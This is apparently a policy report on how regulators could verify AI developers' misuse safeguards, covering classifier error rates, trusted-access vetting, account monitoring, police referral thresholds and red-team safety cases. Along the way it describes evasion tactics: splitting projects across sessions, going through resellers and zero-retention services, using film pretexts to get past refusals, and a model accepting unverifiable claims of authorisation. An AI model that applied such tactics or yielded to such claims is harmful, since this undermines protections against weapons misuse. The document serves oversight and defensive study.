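Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when dangerous conversations are rare. Imagine a service that handles 100 million conversations, of which 10 are dangerous. Its classifier catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It will flag 9 dangerous conversations and about 100,000 harmless ones, so about one flag in 11,000 is correct.

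If a reviewer needs three minutes for each flag, reading them all takes 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. A reviewer who sees one real case in every 11,000 flags will probably start to skim. Halving the false alarms would still leave 50,000. For half of the flags to be real, the classifier could wrongly flag only nine of the 100 million conversations.

It therefore makes sense to set a much higher threshold for human review than for automatic blocking. A wrong block gives the user a refusal or a weaker answer, but a wrong referral lets a stranger read a private conversation, and a wrong report to the police could do serious harm. The developer might block all 100,000 flagged conversations automatically and send reviewers only the thousand with the highest scores. Reviewers would then see few of the ambiguous cases for which the Frontier Model Forum considers people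 valuable, and they might never see a careful attacker's request.

The example also shows why a legal minimum for the catch rate would be hard to enforce. If the law required 90%, an inspector could not tell from live traffic whether the developer complied. The one missed conversation is among 99.9 million that the classifier did not flag, and an inspector who read a million of those at random would have about a 1% chance of finding it. Even if the inspector knew all ten dangerous conversations, ten would be too few to judge by, since a classifier with a true catch rate of 70% would catch at least nine of them about 15% of the time.

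A regulator would therefore have to measure the catch rate on a test set. The result would depend heavily on who wrote the test, because blunt requests are easier to catch than a skilled attacker's.

As with refusals, the rule would also need a limit on false alarms. This is much easier to check because nearly every flag is false, so the share of traffic flagged almost equals the false-alarm rate, and an inspector can calculate it without reading any conversations. How strict each figure should be is a political choice. If raising the catch rate from 90% to 99% made false alarms ten times as common, the service would block 900,000 more harmless conversations to stop, on average, 0.9 more dangerous ones. That might still be worthwhile if the dangerous conversation concerned a pandemic virus.

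### What an inspector could examine

Inspectors should start with the code, including the software around the classifier. During the bounty programme, one reported attack seemed to have defeated the prototype completely. Sharma and colleagues found that the classifier had flagged the harmful text, but a programming error let up to 128 more tokens reach the user. Testing the classifier by itself would not have revealed the error. Inspectors should also check that a probe matches the model it guards, because developers generally have to retrain probes for each new model version.

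Threshold settings can't be interpreted without knowing the classifier, since a score of 0.8 from one classifier may correspond to 0.3 from another. An inspector could run a stored set of exchanges through a copy of the classifier at the declared settings and count how many it blocks. After any change to the classifier or its settings, the inspector would repeat the run and compare the counts.

A list of exemptions should cover customers exempted after vetting, research projects, internal uses and whole products, which are easy to overlook. For example, Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards than Fable 5.1 and is open directly only to vetted users, but it also powers Claude Security, a code-scanning tool that every Claude Enterprise customer can use. This may be safe, because a scanner gives users less freedom than a chat window, but an inspector who checked only the list of vetted customers would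 miss it.

Logs can show whether the classifier runs on the traffic it should cover, even if they record only the time, product, classifier version, score and action taken, and not the text. The inspector could compare the number of exchanges scored with the number the company billed. If it billed 100 million and scored 97 million, then 3 million went unchecked or fell under an exemption. The inspector should also ask the company to explain any sudden drop in one product's escalation rate.

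Inspectors will often be unable to read the conversations themselves. Anthropic lets eligible customers use Fable 5.1 with zero data retention, and plans a system that stores the data in cloud infrastructure under the customer's sole control. These arrangements protect confidential work, but an inspector would need the customer's cooperation to check whether a particular flag was justified.

An inspector could use harmless test strings to check from outside whether the classifiers are running. Makers of antivirus software have long used a short, harmless file that their products treat as a virus, so that customers can see whether the scanner is on. A regulator and a developer could similarly agree on meaningless phrases and train the classifiers to flag them. The inspector would send the phrases from ordinary accounts in each product. To test the output classifier, the inspector would ask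 the model to repeat a phrase that only that classifier flags. A block would show that the classifier was running on that route at that moment, but not how well it recognises real danger. The classifier itself would have to process the phrases, because a developer could otherwise pass the test with a simple word search.

### Easy to confirm, easy to switch off

A classifier is easier to verify than refusal training because it is a separate component with its own files, version number and settings. An inspector can copy it, run it on stored exchanges and measure its errors without running the main model. The effects of refusal training are spread through the parameters that hold everything else the model has learned, so an inspector can observe them only in the model's answers.

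The same separation makes a classifier easy to remove. Training refusals away changes the model's parameters, which a comparison with the inspected version would reveal, but switching off a classifier leaves the model unchanged. This is true even of a probe, which only reads the activations. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical parameters, so an inspector who confirmed that a server held the right model would not know which of the two sets of safeguards applied to its users. Proving that the classifiers stay on requires evidence from the running service. Anthropic also relaxes some classifiers for customers it has vetted, so an inspector who found one off would still have to ask who was using the model and whether the company had properly approved them.

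## Identity checks and tiers of access

Refusals and classifiers block vaccine researchers as well as attackers. Know-your-customer checks, a term from banking, let a developer lift some of those blocks for the researchers and keep them for everyone else. By late 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind offered such trusted access for cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic has published unusually detailed rules for cybersecurity, and a programme for biology or chemistry could work in much the same way.

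### From sign-up to withdrawal

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers:

| Tier | Who may apply | Examples of permitted work | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, writing code that exploits a flaw | Up to 75 |
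| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised high-risk tests of critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 |

For example, a small firm might test companies' networks by trying, with permission, to break into them. One of its administrators applies for the whole organisation and supplies its legal name, address and business registration number. The administrator also needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. The firm then describes its work.

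For Red Team Access, the firm needs a credential such as a testing accreditation or recent public credit for finding a software flaw. Without one, it can instead show that it has been registered for at least a year, describes its services publicly, employs two certified testers and has recently worked for a client. It must also attest that it has security controls, including background checks and phishing-resistant logins.

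Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks. It reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. A firm that qualifies for a lower tier can use that tier while it waits for a decision on a higher one. Firms must apply separately for approval for work on clients' systems.

Monitoring continues after approval. By default, Anthropic retains members' data and has people review automated flags. Extortion and the mass destruction of data remain forbidden in every tier, and the biology safeguards stay on. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

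Organisations that already have an exemption from data retention can keep it for their internal work under the programme. Anthropic may therefore not store the conversations of some customers with the loosest cyber safeguards. An inspector should ask for a list of these customers.

### Identity and intent

An identity check compares a person's claim with a record that somebody else keeps, such as a passport or a company register, and an inspector can repeat the comparison. No such record shows a person's intentions, so companies rely on things that usually accompany good ones, such as a known employer, a professional record, or an institution that supervises the work.

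In cybersecurity, a provider can confirm part of a user's stated purpose, because breaking into a system is legitimate if the owner has agreed to it. Anthropic requires in-house and government testing teams to confirm in advance that someone with authority over the systems has approved each test. In biology, no one's consent can make a question about a dangerous virus harmless. OpenAI looks at institutions' biosafety and security controls, among other signs, before giving selected ones a less restricted service through its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*. Those controls are evidence that an institution supervises its scientists, but they are little evidence of what an individual scientist plans to do.

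Having the model ask users about their intentions would not help much, because anyone can claim to be authorised. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. The company therefore has to make the check outside the conversation and record the result in account settings that the user can't change.

Companies that apply for OpenAI's cyber programme agree that their answers and attestations become part of their contract. OpenAI can then act against an applicant who lied, but only if someone discovers the lie.

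### The other programmes

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that OpenAI later added higher tiers for customers willing to do more to prove they are legitimate defenders. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, individuals must pass a government ID check and, since 1 September, have also needed a passkey (a login credential) stored in a physical device. Members without one return to standard access.

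OpenAI has two main routes for biology. Organisations can apply to use its mainline models for legitimate biological work by describing themselves and their planned uses through *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. The second route is GPT-Rosalind, a more specialised model that OpenAI began previewing with selected business customers in April. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) lists the criteria as work towards better human health, legitimate research, and strong security and governance. OpenAI opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September (*Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026).

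*Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) announced Fairwind, Google's cyber programme for governments and trusted partners, on 2 September. The programme offers a version of Gemini for cybersecurity and an agent that finds and repairs flaws in code (Google DeepMind, *Fairwind Program*). Google checks each applicant's security history and ethical record. Partners may give access only to their internal security teams and must track how employees use the tools, so an inspector would need to see the partners' records as well as Google's.

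In biology, Google DeepMind (2026) gives trusted researchers its latest systems for designing vaccines and other countermeasures. Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) reports more than 15 partnerships with governments, biosecurity organisations and researchers over the previous year.

Anthropic's biology programme is newer. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* reports that in August the company still limited biology and chemistry researchers to its Opus models while it set up an access programme with the US government. By November, researchers could apply to its Life Sciences Verification Program for access to the stronger *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

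### One model, several configurations

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share the same parameters, so any difference in what their users can do comes from what Anthropic puts around the model. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 with the safeguards off on flaws in an old version of Firefox, the model wrote a working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts.

A member of the public using Fable 5.1 would get a very different result. Its classifiers fired consistently across all of Anthropic's tests of cyber capability, and on most interfaces a flagged request goes to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic therefore considers Fable 5.1 nearly identical to Opus 4.8 in its performance on cyber tasks. An inspector who certified the underlying model after testing only Fable 5.1 would have learned almost nothing about what Mythos customers can do with it.

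Even written instructions can change how often a model gives harmful responses. In one test of harmful requests, Anthropic ran a model without the additional safeguards it uses in production. The model responded harmlessly 94.67% of the time through the programming interface and 99.53% of the time on the Claude website, where Anthropic adds standing instructions to every conversation. It therefore gave harmful responses about eleven times as often without those instructions.

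An inspection result thus applies to a deployment configuration, which is one model together with the safeguards, tools and access rules that apply to a given group of users. Anthropic's cyber programme alone has three tiers, each with its own safeguards. A certificate would have to name the model version, safeguards, tier and product, as in GovAI's proposal to report results for each configuration. It would also expire quickly. By mid-November Anthropic had replaced both versions with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are again a single model.

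General benchmarks are poor at distinguishing such configurations. Anthropic reports 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 on a set of scientific research tasks. An inspector would learn more by sending BioTIER's researcher-only prompts from both a public account and a vetted one. Governments already have some access of this kind. According to SecurityBrief UK, OpenAI gave the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute its restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber model to evaluate.

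### What banking regulators found

Banks have had to check their customers for decades. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the international standards against money laundering and rates countries on technical compliance and effectiveness. Technical compliance is whether a country has the laws and powers that the FATF's 40 recommendations require. Effectiveness is whether its system achieves 11 outcomes, such as banks taking adequate measures to prevent laundering.

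The two ratings differ widely. In its 2022 *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards*, the FATF found that 76% of countries had satisfactorily implemented the recommendations, up from 36% in 2012. Yet 97% of the 120 countries it had assessed were rated only low or moderate on the effectiveness of private-sector preventive measures. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first covers all the recommendations and the second covers a single outcome. A fairer comparison is between laws and results on finding out who really owns a company, where about half of countries had the necessary laws but only about one in ten achieved the intended result.

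A regulator that only confirmed that AI developers had identity checks could therefore report high compliance even if the checks did little. The FATF's assessors also look for signs that banks act on what they find. They ask, for example, how far banks refuse business when they cannot complete a customer's checks. They rely mainly on interviews, statistics and case examples for this, and leave detailed file reviews to national supervisors.

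The US federal examination manual tells bank examiners to sample recently opened accounts. The sample should include higher-risk customers, accounts opened through third parties, accounts opened as exceptions to the usual rules, and customers the bank identified without documents. Staff are most likely to have skipped a step in these cases.

### How an inspector could test the checks

An inspector of trusted access could also start with a random sample of approval files. If 5% of approvals lacked the required evidence, a sample of 60 files would have a 95% chance of including at least one such file. Sampling is much less likely to find a rare impostor. If five of 5,000 approved customers were impostors, the same sample would include one only about 6% of the time, and that customer's file might look normal.

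The inspector should therefore add files from the riskier groups, such as customers approved after an earlier refusal and those who applied through another company's platform. Anthropic asks applicants for links to sources it can check independently, such as public registries, and the inspector could follow the same links. Applicants can also download their applications, so the inspector could ask some of them for copies to compare with the company's files.

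A regulator could test whether the checks stop somebody who lies by applying under false identities. It could register a company, build a website and submit a forged test report. It would need legal authority and ideally the cooperation of the agencies that issue identity documents. If the developer rejected 30 such applications in a row, the regulator could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 10% of similar ones would succeed. A patient attacker could still get through, because Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days. With a 10% chance on each of seven independent attempts, the attacker would succeed at least once about half the time.

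Counts of refusals and withdrawals are easier to collect. A programme with thousands of approvals and no refusals is suspicious, but a high refusal rate may only mean that the form is confusing. In a forum post, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher described passing OpenAI's identity check and still being turned down. The account is unverified, but it illustrates why an inspector should ask for the reason behind each refusal. It would also help to count applicants separately from applications, and to record how many people were eventually approved with the same evidence.

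Some rules can be checked without sampling. For example, OpenAI requires individual members of its cyber programme to use a passkey, so a search of its records could list every member who has kept access without one.

### Shared accounts, resellers and insiders

Most of these methods check a person's identity only at approval, but someone else may later use the account. An employee can lend a colleague a login, and a thief can take over a computer that is already signed in. Passkeys make stolen passwords much less useful, but they can't stop an approved user from willingly sharing access.

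The gap is larger for organisations. Anthropic verifies the organisation and the person applying. An administrator can then add users without a new application. Red Team Access is open only to members of the team named in the application, but an in-house team gives Anthropic only its name, its leader and an approximate headcount. Anthropic depends on the customer to vet everyone else. An inspector could visit a sample of customers and compare each one's list of users with its payroll, although this would extend the inspection to firms that have never built an AI model.

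Access can also pass through resellers. Anthropic lets approved security firms use its models for clients if the firm's own staff operate the model and the client receives only the finished work. It does not yet accept applications for products in which customers can prompt the model themselves. Google forbids partners to share or sell access. An inspector can read these contracts, but the approval file would not show whether a reseller had broken them. Legitimate intermediaries are becoming more common. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* described work with security companies to build Mythos 5 into existing products.

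A qualified person with bad intentions is harder still to catch, because all their documents are genuine. In 2010 the US Department of Justice concluded that a scientist at the Army's biodefence laboratory had sent the 2001 anthrax letters, although he had died before he could stand trial. Someone with his job and record would probably have passed any check described here. Vetting still limits who has dangerous access and gives investigators a list of names, which may deter some of the people on it. But if the wrong person is approved, only what they do afterwards could reveal the mistake.

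### Privacy

Trusted access links a person's passport and face to the questions they ask. This may make a scientist with unpublished results uncomfortable and endanger someone whose government wants to read their questions. A breach could expose the identity documents and the list of people with access to the most dangerous tools.

One reply is that most people never need to apply, because the public versions still help with ordinary work, including everyday secure programming. A developer could also have a separate company check the documents and pass on only the result. This would limit what the developer knows, but inspectors can't re-examine a passport that nobody has kept. FATF rules resolve the same conflict in favour of records, and require banks to keep customer files for at least five years after the relationship ends. A less intrusive rule might have inspectors sample files within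 a few months of approval. The company would then delete the documents and keep a note of what it checked and when.

### Researchers who cannot qualify

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the strongest tools. Their decisions can depend on where an applicant works. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed reasons why an organisation might not qualify, including its legal environment and the risk that somebody would divert the capabilities or compel the organisation to give access.

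Mythos 5.1 was available only to certain US organisations at launch, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026). Its predecessor, Mythos 5, had been subject to US export controls, and when the government lifted them, Anthropic restored access for a set of US organisations.

Researchers in poorer countries are likely to have the most trouble getting access. A public laboratory that studies local outbreaks may have good scientists but no security certificate, no service agreement with OpenAI and no budget for a paid plan. Its government may keep business or identity records that a foreign company can't easily check. Such a laboratory may be the first to find a new pathogen, and its questions about that pathogen are the kind that safeguards for general users block.

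The companies have a partial answer. Individuals can apply for Anthropic's Defense Access with a passport and a phone, and OpenAI now offers GPT-Rosalind to eligible organisations worldwide. Anthropic has also extended Project Glasswing, an access programme for cyber defenders, to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, and promises in *Expanding Project Glasswing* to expand it further in the United States and overseas. But individuals who apply with a passport can get only the lowest cyber tier, and eligibility for the biology programmes depends on institutions.

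A safeguard duty could reduce the unfairness by requiring published criteria, reasons for each refusal and an appeal to someone outside the company. Regulators could also accept other evidence, such as confirmation from a health ministry or regional public-health body that a laboratory exists and does the work it describes. This would make the checks slower and more expensive, and a corrupt official could vouch for the wrong people. But if regulators rejected such evidence, well-funded institutions in rich countries would get the better tools even where a poorer laboratory needed them more urgently.

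## Monitoring accounts and reporting abuse

A classifier usually checks a single exchange or conversation, but an attacker can spread a project over many. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind therefore also monitor account activity. When the companies find abuse, they can ban the user, warn other developers or tell the police. Each company largely sets its own rules for these decisions.

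### From a flag to a referral

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, better at spreading and at evading the immune system. The application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. Although the classifier had blocked every related exchange, this combination led Anthropic's staff to investigate. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it.

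Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that hid the users' location, and shared its findings with the affected AI developers and government authorities. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using new subscriptions under new identities.

Each step in this process has a higher threshold than the last. A classifier's flag can be enough to start a review, and Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* reports that some leads also come from partners and public sources. Investigators then decide whether the user broke the company's usage policy. Any breach of the terms, even one unrelated to weapons, can justify a ban. For example, Anthropic banned two researchers who had worked on toxins for evading its regional restrictions. An inspector who searched only for bans labelled "biological weapons" might therefore miss both.

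Anthropic shares findings with other developers "where appropriate", so it decides when to do so. Sharing them matters because abusers move between models. The chikungunya platform's developer, for example, used a competitor's model for prompts that Claude would refuse. The threshold for referral to the police is usually the strictest, and a 2026 mass shooting in Canada showed how serious the consequences of that threshold can be.

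### What the threshold decided at Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, five of them students at the local secondary school. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier. Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, confirmed in a letter to Canadian ministers that an automated system had detected the account and that human reviewers had considered referring it to the police. About a dozen employees debated the case and some urged managers to warn the authorities, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in UNN's *New details emerge in the Tumbler Ridge mass murder case*. Management decided not to warn them.

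CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) quotes OpenAI's threshold for police referral as "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The company said it avoided reporting too readily because unannounced police visits can be distressing and referrals raise privacy concerns. It has since made the criteria more flexible, so that a user need not have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account if it discovered it today, so the new criteria alone would turn a ban into a police referral on the same evidence.

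Nobody knows whether a referral would have prevented the shooting, but the ban did not keep the shooter off ChatGPT. After the police released the shooter's name, OpenAI found a second account that its system for detecting repeat offenders had missed.

Canada's culture minister, Marc Miller, blamed "an egregious human error", according to Global News' *B.C. calls social media ban for kids ‘promising’* (2026). OpenAI said the case had fallen below the threshold. Better training or a second reviewer would be the remedy for human error, but if OpenAI is right, the rule itself was at fault. An inspector with the case file could have investigated which explanation was correct. But two weeks after the shooting, BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure* reported that OpenAI had not shown the conversations to the Canadian government.

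Bill C-34, which the government introduced in June, would require chatbot companies to reduce the risk of harmful content and to have a protocol for users who express a desire to commit violence. It does not set the national threshold for reporting threats that British Columbia wanted, and Miller called a duty to inform the authorities "a different step". The bill was not yet law on 29 September, according to CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026). British Columbia had sued OpenAI in California on 21 September, claiming that the company should have warned the police. Parminder Kumar Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, notes that no court has applied such a duty to an AI company.

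A threshold based on imminent violence suits shootings better than weapons programmes, which can take years. The chikungunya researchers threatened nobody, and Anthropic does not claim that they meant any harm. Their case would probably not have met OpenAI's threshold for referral, yet Anthropic thought it serious enough to tell governments. A safeguard duty for weapons of mass destruction would therefore need its own threshold, which might depend on the pathogen, the planned changes to it and the user's efforts to hide the work.

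### What developers and terrorists have disclosed

Anthropic's report covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes five biological cases and six involving conventional weapons, a category of misuse the company has identified only since its November 2025 report. In the most advanced conventional case, a group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests. The group test-fired a guided rocket, and when the test apparently failed, it returned to Claude within hours to find out why.

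The biological cases are harder to judge. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about adapting bird flu to mammals. Anthropic says its classifiers had confined this work to its weakest models, which gave mainly clerical help. In another case, a customer of an unauthorised reseller used the much stronger Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifiers did not block it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions, countries and pathogens, so outsiders cannot check its judgments.

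Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* calls it encouraging that Anthropic detected and disrupted these attempts. But a company can report only the cases it found, so its reports would look just as encouraging if it had missed most other attempts.

Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge gathered evidence independently of the companies. For a study published in July 2026, she conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, an armed jihadist movement in Nigeria. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that they described using ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek to help design explosives, repair weapons and plan attacks. Both main factions had specialist AI units that took questions from lower-ranking fighters, managed accounts on several platforms and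 switched when a company blocked one.

According to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*, the units had five to 20 people, who sometimes got around refusals by saying they needed the details for a film. Each company would have seen only part of their activity, and one account could contain many people's questions. DW reports that other extremists split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions, which also makes it harder to link an account to a person.

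The study relies on what former members remember and chose to tell. Most of the AI use dates from 2024, and the companies say their safeguards have improved since then. Juelich did not measure how much the tools helped or test current safeguards, and the uses she documented involved conventional weapons, although some interviewees were open to mass-casualty ones. An inspector could still use her work to ask all six companies which of these accounts they had noticed at the time. A company that still had the records but had noticed none of the accounts would need to explain why.

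### What deleted conversations hide

Companies often don't have records of their customers' requests. The chikungunya platform sent its customers' requests through a service with zero data retention. Its developers also used Claude through other accounts, where Anthropic could see how they discussed their customers and built the platform. After the bans, the platform's customers continued to reach Claude through partners with zero data retention.

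Deleting conversations early causes a similar problem. If a company deletes them after 30 days and a user spreads a project evenly over six months, a reviewer who opens the account on the last day can read only about a sixth of the project. The weapons developers in Anthropic's report split their work across sessions so that no single session would reveal the whole project, and early deletion makes this tactic much more effective. An inspector who arrives a year later may find only a note that the case was closed.

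A regulator could require companies to preserve an account's history as soon as a reviewer opens a case. This would affect few users, but it could not restore conversations the company had already deleted or never stored. Keeping everyone's conversations for longer would mean fewer were missing, but it would reduce users' privacy more. Anthropic concludes that safe access to advanced biology will require some data retention as well as checks on users and their institutions.

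### Two existing reporting duties

US law already requires private companies to report suspected crimes by their customers. The rules for banks differ sharply from those for online providers that find child sexual abuse material.

| | Banks' suspicious activity reports | Reports of child sexual abuse material |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to look | Yes, through a monitoring programme | None |
| Trigger | Knowledge, suspicion or reason to suspect, generally for transactions of $5,000 or more | Actual knowledge of apparent material |
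| Deadline | Usually 30 days after detection | As soon as reasonably possible |
| Recipient | The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network | The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a non-profit clearinghouse |
| Records kept | Five years | One year |

The law requires banks to examine their transactions, even if they have nothing to report. Online providers must report abuse material they find, but they do not have to look for it. If AI developers only had to report the abuse they found, a company could reduce its reports to almost nothing by switching off its monitoring.

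Congress had a constitutional reason not to require providers to search. If the government ordered providers to search private messages, courts might treat the providers as government agents and exclude evidence they found without a warrant. Banks mostly avoid this problem because the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Miller* (1976) that customers have no protected expectation of privacy in their bank's records. A conversation with a chatbot seems closer to a private letter than to a bank statement, so a duty to monitor conversations would probably face a challenge in court.

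A reviewer looking for weapons misuse has to form a suspicion from the pattern and context of a user's questions, much as a bank does with a customer's transactions. Software can detect known child sexual abuse images, which are already illegal to possess, by comparing images with a list. No equivalent list exists for questions about viruses, and most such questions are lawful.

### Reading the count

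Suppose provider A has ten abusers and detects three, while provider B has three and detects them all. Each files three reports. A regulator who saw only the reports would rate the providers equally, although seven abusers remain active at A and none at B. If A improved its monitoring and found all ten, it would file ten reports and might look more dangerous than B.

Published counts of bans have the same weakness. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, but these were only the cases with enough detail to study. One person can also open several accounts, so the number of bans can exceed the number of people banned.

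A regulator could tell A from B by planting test accounts that behave like abusers and recording how many each provider detects. Five accounts might be enough, because if A detects 30% of abusers, it would catch all five only about once in 400 tries, while B would catch them every time.

Estimating the number of real abusers takes more accounts. If A caught six out of 20, its estimated detection rate would be 30%, and dividing its three reports by that rate would give the correct total of ten. But the 95% interval for the detection rate runs from about 12% to 54%, so the total could be from about six to 25. That range doesn't yet allow for chance in the number of reports.

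The estimate also assumes that real abusers are as easy to detect as the planted ones. A regulator could make the test realistic by copying methods from the threat reports, such as splitting a project across sessions or connecting through a reseller. After a ban, it could open a second account to see how long the provider takes to recognise the same user. The tests would need to run for weeks, and whoever receives the referrals would have to know which accounts are fake so that police don't waste time on them. The test still would not cover undiscovered methods.

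### Why a duty to report can bury the useful reports

A company that faces a fine for missing a real case, but no penalty for a needless report, has good reason to report almost everything. Suppose the fine is $1 million and a report costs $50 to file. If every missed case eventually comes to light, filing is cheaper whenever the chance that a flag is real exceeds one in 20,000. If one in 11,000 of its classifier's flags were real, the company would save money by sending every flag to the police. Bruno (2026), in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*, warns that a blanket rule to report every disturbing conversation would threaten privacy and overwhelm the police.

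Regulators could require companies to have a person review each case before reporting it, and send reports first to a specialist body that can tell a vaccine study from a weapons project. They could also penalise careless reports, but companies might then hold back doubtful cases such as the Tumbler Ridge account.

### What the case files can confirm

An inspector can readily confirm that monitoring and reporting are in place, because the company can show its written thresholds, its review staff and its contacts at other developers and the police. The inspector should also ask for earlier versions of the thresholds, since OpenAI's revision changed how it would handle the same account.

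To check that the system is operating, the inspector could trace a random sample of flags through the company's records to see who reviewed each one, how long the review took and why the case ended as it did. The sample should include cases that reviewers closed without a referral, because a sample of only completed referrals would have missed the Tumbler Ridge account.

Testers can only partly confirm that monitoring is effective. By planting accounts that imitate abusers, they can measure how often a company detects known kinds of abuse and how long its bans last, which they could not learn from the number of reports. This method does not reveal how many real abusers use methods the testers did not think to copy, or how many have moved to another company's model.

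## Testing whether the safeguards work as a set

An inspector can test refusal training, classifiers, identity checks and monitoring one at a time, but an attacker faces all of them together. The inspector can't tell from the separate results how strong the combination is. For example, if refusal training and a classifier each stop 90% of dangerous requests, only 1% get through both when their failures are independent, but 10% get through when the same disguise fools both, so the second layer adds nothing. The Frontier Model Forum makes no claim about the best combination of safeguards, because researchers are still studying how to measure resistance to new kinds of attack.

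### Five steps for a developer

The AI Security Institute, the UK government's main body for testing AI models, has proposed a general five-step procedure in *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025). The developer carries out all five steps.

The developer starts by stating what its safeguards must achieve, ideally naming the attackers it has in mind and its assumptions. It can do this by restating its usage policy as requirements. For example, a rule against using the model for cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent such use. The developer then lists the safeguards it plans to use. Some stop people who have access from getting harmful answers, some keep attackers from getting access, and others keep these safeguards effective over time.

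Next, the developer collects evidence that these safeguards are sufficient. The evidence can come from red teams, fixed sets of test questions and automated attacks. Outsiders should run the tests or review them. The developer also plans regular retests because new jailbreaks keep appearing. Finally, it decides whether the evidence and the plan together show that the safeguards meet the requirement and will continue to meet it. The institute would like developers to share this reasoning with third parties and publish it, with redactions if necessary.

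The first step would help an inspector most. A red team can refute a company's promise to hold off a beginner for three months, but could hardly refute a promise of "robust safeguards". However, the developer both writes the requirement and judges its own compliance. Under a safeguard duty, a regulator would have to take over at least one of those jobs.

### From red-team hours to a curve

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), several of whom are at the institute, work through the five steps for an imaginary developer. The developer wants to show that its safeguarded model does not raise expected large-scale harm above a set threshold. They assume that, without safeguards, the model could give meaningful help, so the developer, like Anthropic now with Mythos 5, cannot argue that its model is too weak to matter.

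The attacker in the example is a novice, defined by Clymer and colleagues as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. The example therefore leaves out the well-resourced groups that Anthropic thinks an unsafeguarded Mythos 5 could help. A developer would need a separate safety case for those groups. That case would be harder to make because the method requires red-team members who are more competent than the attackers they stand in for.

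Specialists first write a set of harmful requests that represents the path to a particular weapon. A red team then tries to get the safeguarded model to answer them. Its members can reword, split up or reorder the requests and use anything a novice could, including jailbreaks bought on a black market. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unsafeguarded model's answer. For each red team member, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent evading the safeguards. It then combines these curves and extends them beyond the length of the test.

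The curve is useful only if the team tries hard, so Clymer and colleagues pay close attention to its incentives. Contractors receive a wage and a bonus that grows with the risk they demonstrate, and the developer drops those who perform much worse than the others. Outsiders in a bounty programme earn money only for requests they fulfil. Nobody on the team may own shares in the company, since shareholders would benefit if the model passed. The developer may not train the model on the team's attacks, except through routine fixes it would also make in normal service. SecureBio likewise forbids companies to train on its evaluations, and gives them only summary scores so that they cannot work on individual tasks. An inspector could check most of these conditions from contracts and payment records.

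Account bans need a separate test. If the developer kept banning its red team, the members would spend most of their time opening new accounts instead of looking for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer instead tells a member when a ban would have happened and adds a penalty to that member's time. To set the penalty, a second team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. If a new account takes two days and a member would have been banned five times, the developer adds ten days. Experts adjust the figure for methods that would work but that the team cannot legally use.

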